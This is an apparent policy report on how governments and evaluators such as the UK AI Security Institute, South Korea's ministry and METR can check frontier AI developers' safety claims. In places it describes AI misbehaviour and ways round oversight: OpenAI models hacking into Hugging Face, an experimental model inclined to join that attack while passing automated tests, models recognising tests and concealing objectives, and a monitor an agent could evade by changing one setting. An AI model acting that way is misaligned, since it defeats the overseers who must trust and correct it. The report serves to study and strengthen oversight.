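The government has other ties to the companies. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new state biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory's budget is separate from the institute's, but a minister deciding whether to confront either company would have to consider what the laboratory might lose.

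### The case for voluntary access

The institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release. The best argument for relying on these agreements is speed. CEPA reports that when Anthropic decided its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, the institute was the only non-American organisation that got access to judge its safety. Within a week, the institute had published an evaluation in which it warned that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

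Supporters also expect developers to be more candid with a body that cannot punish them. An engineer who suspects that a safeguard is weak can ask the institute to attack it without handing evidence to a prosecutor. The developer also benefits because government testers can draw on secret information about weapons and hostile states that a private company doesn't have.

The European Commission waited much longer for Mythos, but its legal powers had not yet taken effect, so the wait doesn't show that such powers cause delays. Drug companies ask the FDA for advice on their trial plans even though it can later refuse to approve their drugs. Companies can evidently be candid with a regulator, at least when they need its approval.

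Voluntary access could also lead the institute to soften its reports, because a developer can decline to submit its next model if the institute publishes a damaging finding. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the institute's warning about Mythos was blunt. But outsiders can't rule it out, because they don't see what the institute leaves unpublished.

### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

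On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), said the White House wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes another reason: "Because they're American companies."

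The first reason has some merit, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each extra organisation with access is another place from which the model could leak. But the request also meant that Britain would be warned later than the United States.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

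The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working to keep its access (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). It had raised the matter at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. By then, the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

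Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption may have lasted longer, since the White House must have made its request before Politico heard about it.

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust". The quick reversal is some evidence for that, but it took ministers and a royal gathering to restore access that the institute had treated as routine. The institute had no dispute with the developers, but its access depended on a third party, and the companies had no legal duty to Britain that they could cite in reply.

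A British law would have helped only partly. Parliament could require a developer to submit a model for testing before offering it to British customers. If the US government then told the developer to wait, the developer could obey both governments by delaying its British launch, and British customers would not be sold an untested model. The law would do less about models that a developer uses only inside its American offices, or about an attacker abroad who uses a model never sold in Britain.

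Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private testing firms, which the national accreditation service could certify, and to do more research on how to verify claims about AI. This would make the institute useful even when developers withheld their models from it. It would not solve the access problem, though, because private testers would also need access to the models.

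### The ten gaps

On 13 October, two days after the White House's reversal became public, members of a House of Commons committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees describe the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The members put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the institute and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

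The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. It praises the institute's work but notes that the institute "is not a regulator". It also identifies ten gaps in how Britain governs AI safety. The right-hand column below relates each gap to checking a developer's assessment.

| Gap | Consequence for a checker |
|---|---|
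| No definition of acceptable harm | She can confirm a risk estimate but has no standard for calling it too high. |
| No statutory access to models | The developer can refuse to submit a model. |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The developer's own tests may be the only evidence. |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Harm can occur before anyone outside knows that the model exists. |
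| No required safety evidence before release | There may be no assessment to check. |
| No compulsory incident reporting | She cannot compare the assessment with what happened later. |
| No power to restrict or halt a release | The developer can ignore a bad finding. |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible releases | If people can download the model, correcting the assessment will not bring it back. |
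| Inadequate liability and redress | A developer may pay little for harm it wrongly ruled out. |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Employees who know that a claim is false have reason to keep quiet. |

Of these, access, verification and the power to stop a release matter most for an institute, and they depend on one another. An institute with only access could find a serious flaw but could not stop the developer from releasing the model. A minister who could halt releases but had no independent tests would have to rely on the developer's figures. The committee similarly says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

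The committee makes recommendations on every gap and suggests Britain may need five approaches at once: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It wants the government to explain how existing and new laws would work together.

The duty to prevent harm is the broadest of the five. It would cover dangers Parliament has not thought of, but it could be as hard to audit as the EU's rules on "systemic risks" unless someone also filled the first gap in the table by defining acceptable harm.

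The committee also admits that most of the developers are beyond Britain's jurisdiction because their headquarters are in the United States or China. It therefore wants a convention, which it hopes Britain will promote during its G20 presidency in 2027.

By convention, the government replies to a select committee within two months, so a response is due in mid-January 2027. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

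None of this would help the lender's rejected applicants much, because the institute's published research areas do not include discrimination in lending or hiring. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a different group of MPs and peers, looked at harms of that kind. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, and that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the firms that use their systems. It called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

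### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government's first move towards legal powers came through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water from cyberattacks. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would explore using the bill against AI risks too. These included loss of control, where an AI system evades human oversight, and near misses that firms currently have no duty to report.

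A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. The details will be set out in secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under an act) after consultation with industry.

Critics read the clause much more broadly. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that the clause would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. A developer could come under the law as a "critical supplier" to an essential service. For example, if an energy company used an American model to help run its network, both the model and its developer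 could be covered.

The two descriptions are compatible, since a government that wants to know why an AI agent attacked a hospital would need to inspect the agent and question whoever built it. If Smith's reading is right, the clause could give Britain several powers the institute now lacks, including the power to require testing and to penalise refusal. But its reach would depend on who uses the model, so a developer with no customers in essential services might escape it, however dangerous its model.

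Smith objects that the government introduced such a large power at the last stage for substantive amendments, leaving perhaps one day for proper debate. This is a fair complaint about procedure, especially as ministers will write much of the detail afterwards.

Smith also worries about access to foreign models, because Britain has no frontier developer of general-purpose AI of its own. She cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The higher EU figure suggests that stricter rules may lead developers to delay or withhold more releases. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so the 7% must have had another cause, such as data protection rules or commercial choice.

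The bill was in the House of Lords when the government tabled the amendment, and Smith expected peers to debate it on 26 October. The Commons must also agree to any change the Lords make, and the new powers would then still require the secondary legislation. The Commons committee evidently did not think the amendment had solved the problem, since its report a month later still listed the lack of statutory access to models as a gap.

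Ministers are also looking for technical ways to check developers' claims. Narayan told Parliament that the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help. The Cabinet Office has promised more details in the coming months.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. The Act both promotes and regulates the AI industry, so the same ministry has to help Korean AI firms grow and decide when to investigate them.

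Article 12 lets the minister operate an AI safety institute. South Korea had already opened one in November 2024 inside a state electronics laboratory, with plans for about 30 staff. Under the Act, the institute analyses risks, develops tests and standards, works with institutes abroad, and supports the Act's safety requirements for the largest models. This legal basis makes it more secure than its British counterpart, which exists by government decision, though the Act does not require the minister to run an institute. The Act gives powers of investigation to the ministry rather than the institute.

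#### A duty to try

The Act defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loan decisions. Under Article 35, a firm must "endeavour" to assess the effect on fundamental rights before offering a product or service that uses high-impact AI.

A firm that does no assessment can say that it tried, or that it plans to do one later. The Act sets no fine for failing to assess. Instead, it requires public bodies that buy high-impact AI to give priority to products that have an assessment. This could persuade a firm that sells to hospitals or government agencies, but it would give little incentive to a lender that sells only to the public. It also rewards a firm for having an assessment whether or not the assessment is accurate.

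Article 34 imposes firmer duties. A firm with a high-impact system must have a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, arrange human oversight, and keep records of its actions. If the lender's model counted as high-impact, the lender would have to arrange for people to supervise it and document how they did so. It would still not have to publish, or even calculate, the error rate for applicants with short credit histories.

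Article 32 requires something closer to a risk report for the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations that also meet other criteria in the implementing decree. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the ministry. Britain has no such requirement. Only the developer knows how many calculations were used in training, and its figure is one of the claims that better verification technology might eventually make it possible to check.

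#### Investigations and fines

Article 40 gives the ministry powers that the British institute lacks. The ministry can order a firm to hand over documents and send officials to the firm's premises to inspect its records if it finds or suspects a breach of certain duties, or if somebody complains.

Those duties include the ones on human oversight and on the largest models, but not the duty to attempt an impact assessment. In the lender's case, officials who received a complaint could investigate a failure of human oversight, and could discover from the loan officers' logs that the officers had skipped most of the files. They could not open a case merely because the lender's impact assessment was false or missing.

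As in New York, few affected people would know enough to complain, and Article 40 gives the ministry no general power to inspect a random sample of firms that appear to be complying.

If officials find a breach, the ministry can order the firm to stop or correct it. A firm that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The same maximum applies to a firm that fails to tell users they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, and to a large foreign company that fails to appoint a representative in South Korea. A developer that neglects its duties on the largest models is fined only if it then disobeys an order.

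A $20,000 fine is trivial for a frontier developer. New York's hiring law allows more than 25 times that amount for one violation that continues for a year. An order to correct a breach may matter more than the fine, especially to a Korean company that depends on the government's goodwill. A foreign developer has less to fear from such an order, but the requirement to appoint a local representative gives the ministry someone to send it to.

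The ministry has not yet shown how it will use these powers. It promised a grace period until at least 22 January 2027, during which it will impose no fines and will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. This is a reasonable concession to small firms that have never dealt with such rules, and the EU has given its own firms longer by postponing its high-risk requirements. But it also means the Act's first year will produce almost no evidence about whether Korean assessments are true.

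### Expertise or a statute

The two countries have built different halves of a checking body.

| | United Kingdom | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the institute | Government decision | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act |
| Technical capacity | More than 100 specialists | About 30 staff planned at launch |
| Duty to assess frontier models | None in law | Compulsory above the threshold, with results sent to the ministry |
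| Duty to assess high-impact systems | No AI-specific duty | Firms must "endeavour" to do so |
| Compulsory access to evidence | None for the institute; a bill may give the government some | The ministry, after a suspicion or complaint |
| Penalty | None for refusing the institute | Up to 30 million won for disobeying an order |

Suppose a developer tells both governments that its safeguards stop a model from helping with biological weapons. The British institute would know how to attack the safeguards and, if the developer had submitted the model, could report within days that they fail. The South Korean ministry might receive the claim automatically, but it could demand the supporting records only if it suspected a breach. It would then need experts who could tell from those records that the developer's test was too easy.

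The British arrangement has produced more so far than South Korea's. British testers found weaknesses in GPT-5, which has made the public safer. South Korea has barely used its powers, and its weakest provision covers the impact assessment, the document a checker would want to see.

South Korea's legal faults look easier to fix, though. Its parliament could pass one short amendment that changes "endeavour" to "must", adds impact assessments to the duties that officials may investigate, and raises the fines. Recruiting a team of specialists would take longer, and the ministry could not use stronger powers well without one. Britain already has the team, but to give it legal powers, ministers would have to accept a dispute with the developers and perhaps with the United States. September's request showed how quickly Washington can interrupt Britain's current arrangement.

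## What access reveals: METR's reviews of Anthropic and a controlled experiment

METR, a US non-profit, tests frontier AI models but has no legal power over the companies that build them. Like Britain's AI Security Institute, it sees only what developers agree to show it. In 2026, METR reviewed parts of two risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and had much more access for one than for the other. It has published many of the terms it worked under, so outsiders can compare what it saw with what it found.

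Two of the reviews concern "automated R&D", the use of AI to do AI research. If a model helps build a more capable successor, which then helps build the next one, a developer's models could improve faster than its safeguards. The developer holds most of the evidence about how far this has gone.

### The February report and its staff survey

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its own staff used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. When one respondent left a question blank, Anthropic counted it as a negative answer.

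METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had asked whether a model could fully automate research, but a model could greatly speed up research before it replaced any researchers.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Checking the reasoning (the second of the five levels) showed that Anthropic had not supported its claim, but METR needed other evidence to judge whether the claim was true.

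METR had some of Anthropic's non-public material for this review, including material from their earlier work together. Its summary gives no figures for staff, time or payment. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

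### A review written from the report alone

In October, METR published a review of a different section, from Anthropic's August 2026 report. This section covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Another METR team was collecting evidence inside Anthropic for most of that period, but these three reviewers did not have that kind of access.

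Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions. METR changed some wording and improved a method after Anthropic's comments, but kept its conclusions. The right to veto still weakens this kind of review as public evidence, because a company could allow favourable reviews and block unfavourable ones, and readers might never learn that the blocked reviews existed.

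Anthropic also had a say in METR's September assessment of how well another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could do AI research. METR (2026) was unpaid and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could also run its own tests on the model for ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

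### Eleven weeks of inside access

METR put much more work into the November review. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. The review took a little over half a staff-year for one subject, whereas the FDA spends nearly four staff-years on the average new drug application.

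*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received. The list includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. For its benchmark evidence, METR used an index that combines many test results into one score, and compared how fast that score rose before and after October 2025.

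| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The benchmarks alone are compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly threefold acceleration. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well and that the METR team was not unanimous on the conclusion. METR's judgment of "about twice" therefore also depends on other evidence from inside the company. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's. Progress on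 tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work.

Inside access mattered most for the models that Anthropic had not released. Their scores make it hard to believe that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that it had.

Access also let METR compare staff beliefs with the company's data. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer can write code 12 times faster and still wait a week for a training run to finish. A checker who had only a staff survey, as in the February report, could have overestimated the acceleration several times over.

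But METR did not re-test the unreleased models, and it neither asked for nor received them. It analysed scores that Anthropic supplied, much as FDA statisticians re-analyse a drug company's database. It had no equivalent of the FDA's site inspections, so it might have missed an error in the original scores.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Inside access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public in August with what the company had written privately. Brinsa describes both versions and METR's own calculation.

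| Version | Estimate of how much AI speeds up research |
|---|---|
| Public report | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private report | Slightly under 2, and more likely too high than too low; but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from a leading indicator in the private report | 1.97 |

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3, and it didn't reveal that Anthropic thought the figure might already have passed two. Nobody could have discovered this by checking the public report for completeness or faulty reasoning.

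However, Anthropic's August figure and METR's November figure measure slightly different things. The public report compared the pace of Anthropic's research with its likely pace without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's November estimate compares recent progress with progress in an earlier period, and METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. If the total pace has doubled, AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.8 times the earlier one. Anthropic could therefore defend its August statement as literally accurate, even by METR's later estimates.

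The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. Anthropic writes this threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold among the changes since the previous report. In banking, by contrast, a supervisor sets the standard that a bank's model must meet.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' findings and thought Anthropic had crossed it.

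On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. The filing came five days after METR's review, but the review may not have prompted it. Anthropic's stated reason also differs from METR's, which concerned models that existed in July.

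### What Anthropic redacted

METR published its broader findings on the same day as the review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research.

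According to METR, Anthropic said it kept the details confidential because they could help its competitors move faster. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive.

The explanation is reasonable. If a faster race between developers is dangerous, a report that helped competitors speed up would add to the danger. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. They have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself thought often had several plausible interpretations.

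A government body could reduce this problem by reading the full report while the public gets a redacted one, as the European Commission does with audits of online platforms. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress obtain METR's full report, and endorses another writer's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. They had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. When a British financial regulator orders a skilled person report on a bank, the bank can't remove a question this way.

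METR disclosed two further pressures on its independence. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to developers if it criticised redactions.

### The terms at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models had hacked into Hugging Face, on narrower terms than METR had at Anthropic. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this as the only external investigation of the incident and summarises its terms. The table compares the two sets of terms.

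| | October review, Anthropic | November assessment, Anthropic | Inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Three authors, a "relatively lightweight" review | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Three researchers for six days |
| Scope | One section of a risk report | How far AI speeds up research, without the dropped check on computing power | Seven questions agreed in advance |
| Access | The internal report only | The private report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Work at OpenAI's offices, but no queries to the main model involved |
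| Company's rights over the text | Could redact or veto it | Could redact non-public information | Could redact non-public information |

The researchers had planned only two days at OpenAI. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the company agreed to more visits so that the researchers could clear up questions and fix weaknesses in earlier drafts. An institute with a fixed deadline and no right to return would have had to publish a report with those weaknesses.

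### An experiment with access, data and computing power

These cases can't show how much each kind of access contributes, because METR's reviews also differed in length, staff and subject. Goyal and colleagues tried to separate the effects in a simulation. They varied three resources an auditor might have:

- **Access:** how much of the model the auditor can see. At the lowest level, she sees only its answer. At higher levels, she also sees a numerical score behind the answer, and then the values inside the model's hidden layers, the intermediate steps of its calculation.
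- **Data:** how many of the model's answers she can collect.
- **Computing power:** the size of the neural network that she trains to do the audit.

The researchers tried many combinations of these resources on three audit tasks whose answers they already knew, so they could measure how well each simulated auditor performed. They ran each combination 64 times with different random starting conditions.

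#### Measuring a fairness gap

In the first task, the auditor estimated a model's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. For each estimate, the auditor saw between 4 and 100 of the model's answers.

More data reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the auditor's network was reasonably large. A larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

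This is because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers. The auditor needs only those answers, and her main difficulty is having too few of them.

In the earlier example, the lender's reported error rates for applicants with short and longer credit histories differed by 2.4 percentage points. If a checker tests 50 loan files from each group, her estimate of that gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is too wide to check the lender's figure. With 5,000 files from each group, the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points. Seeing the model's hidden layers would not make up for having too few files.

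#### Detecting swapped answers

In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The researchers chose the substitute input so that the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The auditor had to say which answers were genuine. The researchers used 1,500 small models.

They measured success with AUROC, the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

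An auditor who saw only the model's answers scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power she had. On average across all amounts of data and computing power, seeing the model's numerical score added 0.08 to her result, and seeing the hidden layer nearest the answer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More data also helped, up to about 100 queries per model, but a larger network rarely did.

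Suppose the checker can only send test applications to the lender's server. She sends one from a person with a short credit history, whom the model would reject. The lender secretly runs the model on a similar application that it approves, and sends back "approve". The answer is plausible, so she has no reason to suspect it. But the values in the first hidden layer are computed directly from the details of the application, so they can still show which application the model processed.

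Even with full access, the average score rises to only about 0.69, so the checker would miss many swaps. A determined developer might also fake the hidden layers, though Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than faking an answer. The checker could prevent this kind of swap by running the model on a computer she controls, but she would still have to confirm that the lender had given her the model it really uses.

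#### Detecting lies by language models

The third task used four large language models that anyone can download, each with 24 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers used an existing collection of the models' replies, some written after the model had been instructed to lie. The auditor had to pick out the lies without seeing those instructions.

| What the auditor had | Average AUROC |
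|---|---|
| 3,000 replies, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 replies, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 replies, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Access to a single hidden layer was therefore worth slightly more than 30 times as much data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, so a developer that refused to reveal the whole model could still give an auditor most of the benefit by revealing one layer. But the results varied by model. From the text alone, the auditor scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model, so an access rule based on one model could be wrong for another.

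The auditor did much worse on kinds of lies she had not trained on. With full access and the most data, her average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where a model lies by choosing a different answer from the one it would normally give, she did no better than chance on two of the models. More data often made her slightly worse at detecting new lies, perhaps because she had learned the peculiarities of the lies she had trained on.

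#### How far the results apply

The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs, three hidden layers and artificial training data. A lender's model can be far larger, and a frontier model is larger still. The four language models were closer to commercial ones, but the researchers used them in only one kind of audit. Some of the published scores are also the best of the 64 runs, so they are somewhat optimistic. But better auditing methods might achieve more with the same resources.

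The exact numbers will therefore not transfer to real audits, but the reasoning behind the first two results probably will. An average is unreliable without enough cases, and an auditor can't prove from an answer alone which input produced it. An institute that suspects discrimination should first ask for many test cases. If it suspects that the developer is manipulating the test, it should ask to see inside the model or run it independently.

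### Claims that passing a test cannot prove

A model can also mislead the checker without its developer's help. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* argues that some laws call for evidence that tests of a model's behaviour can't provide. The paper's main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during tests gives the same answers as a model without one, so the checker can't tell them apart by testing.

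The paper accepts that behavioural tests are good enough for many other claims. They can measure bias, or show that a model can do something dangerous. If a model writes working attack code once, the tester knows that it can, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't.

Suppose that, before testing, an institute puts the chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective at 10%, and that a harmless model always passes the test. A pass lowers the institute's estimate to about 0.6% if a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, but only to about 8% if a dangerous model usually recognises the test and passes 80% of the time. Repeating the test would not help much if the model recognised it every time.

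The institute doesn't know which of these figures is right, but there are reasons to worry about the second. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites research on how often OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be undergoing a test, which rose from 2% of cases early in one stage of training to over 20% later. It also describes "Hacker-Opus", an experimental Anthropic model with a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's automated tests nevertheless found no severe misalignment in the model.

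To see how widespread the problem is, the paper on behavioural tests coded 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks, comparing the access needed to check their claims with the access independent testers usually have. For all seven that it discusses in detail, testers usually lack some of the access they would need. Singapore's testing framework came closest to a full match, because many of its requirements can be broken into specific tests. California's SB 53 was furthest from one, because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would need access that outside testers generally lack. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act fell in between.

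These ratings involve judgment and assume the access that testers typically had in 2024 and 2025. METR's more recent work at Anthropic shows that a developer can offer more access. Even then, METR examined data about the unreleased models, not their internal workings.

Evidence from inside a model could help. The paper cites one study in which simple detectors that read a model's internal values caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But Goyal and colleagues found that their own detectors often failed on unfamiliar kinds of lies, and a hidden objective could be unfamiliar too. The paper concludes that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone, so it proposes adding them to developers' voluntary testing agreements before writing them into law.

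An institute that received such a claim could question the reasoning and look for counterexamples. If it found none, it should report that the claim remains unverified, not that the model has passed.

### Assessors inside the company

Several people now want evaluators to work inside AI companies for longer periods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving evaluators roughly the same access to internal systems, documents and meetings as the employees who assess the same risks. They would start by examining how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents can access, and whether its models behave as intended.

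A small trial in March 2026 shows why this could be worthwhile. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The system checked only activity that it recognised as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could avoid the monitor by changing one setting so that its activity seemed to come from somewhere else. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

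A risk report could have described this monitor honestly and still been wrong about its coverage. The METR employee found the problem by attacking the working system, a form of re-testing applied to a safeguard instead of a model.

The proposal recommends continuous assessment because developers often change their models and tools. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the company's board, and to a government body if the board did not act.

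Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host such evaluators. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment, though it kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, responded that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Others can't easily repeat a test when only the evaluators inside the company can see the evidence.

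Long stays can also make evaluators less independent. Someone who shares an office with a company's engineers for a year may come to like them, accept their assumptions or hope to be hired. A METR team member was offered a job and declined it, but the offer shows that last risk is real. Resident supervisors can also miss warning signs, as those at JPMorgan did in the London Whale case.

The proposal suggests that colleagues outside the developer should periodically review the evaluators' findings. It also suggests a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor, mainly to protect trade secrets. The waiting period would not apply to jobs at the developer itself.

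Neither measure would stop a developer from ending a voluntary arrangement after a critical report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. A nervous company might be more willing to take part with such a clause, but it could then suppress the findings the public most needs to see.

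## Powers, staff and budget for a body that can verify

Anthropic decided how long and how closely METR could study it. A national institute that has to check assessments from unwilling firms needs legal powers, and enough staff and money to use them.

### The cases compared

The third column of the table uses the five levels of checking.

| Case | Who checked | Levels reached | Power to compel | Source of money | Consequence of a bad finding |
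|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian government systems | Experts chosen by the department | Reasoning, some evidence | Secretariat can ask for documents | The department | Mostly recommendations |
| New York hiring tools | City consumer department | Completeness, with likely errors | Disputed | City budget | Fines for not publishing an audit, none for a poor result |
| Dutch government algorithms | Court of Audit | Evidence | Government records | State budget | Recommendations |
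| Bank risk models | European Central Bank (ECB) | Evidence; comparison with actual losses for market risk | Records and premises | Levy on banks | More capital, or loss of the model |
| Medicines | FDA | Evidence, re-analysis, comparison with use | Patient data and trial sites | 77% industry fees | No approval |
| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA, largely through Boeing staff | Reasoning, on outdated documents | Could refuse approval | Public money; Boeing paid its own staff | Grounding, after two crashes |
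| Online platforms | European Commission | Completeness (TikTok Lite); comparison with use (Temu) | Documents, data and premises | Fee on platforms | Fines of up to 6% of turnover |
| AI models in the EU | AI Office | Requests for evidence so far | Documents and model tests, but not premises | EU budget | Fines, restriction or recall |
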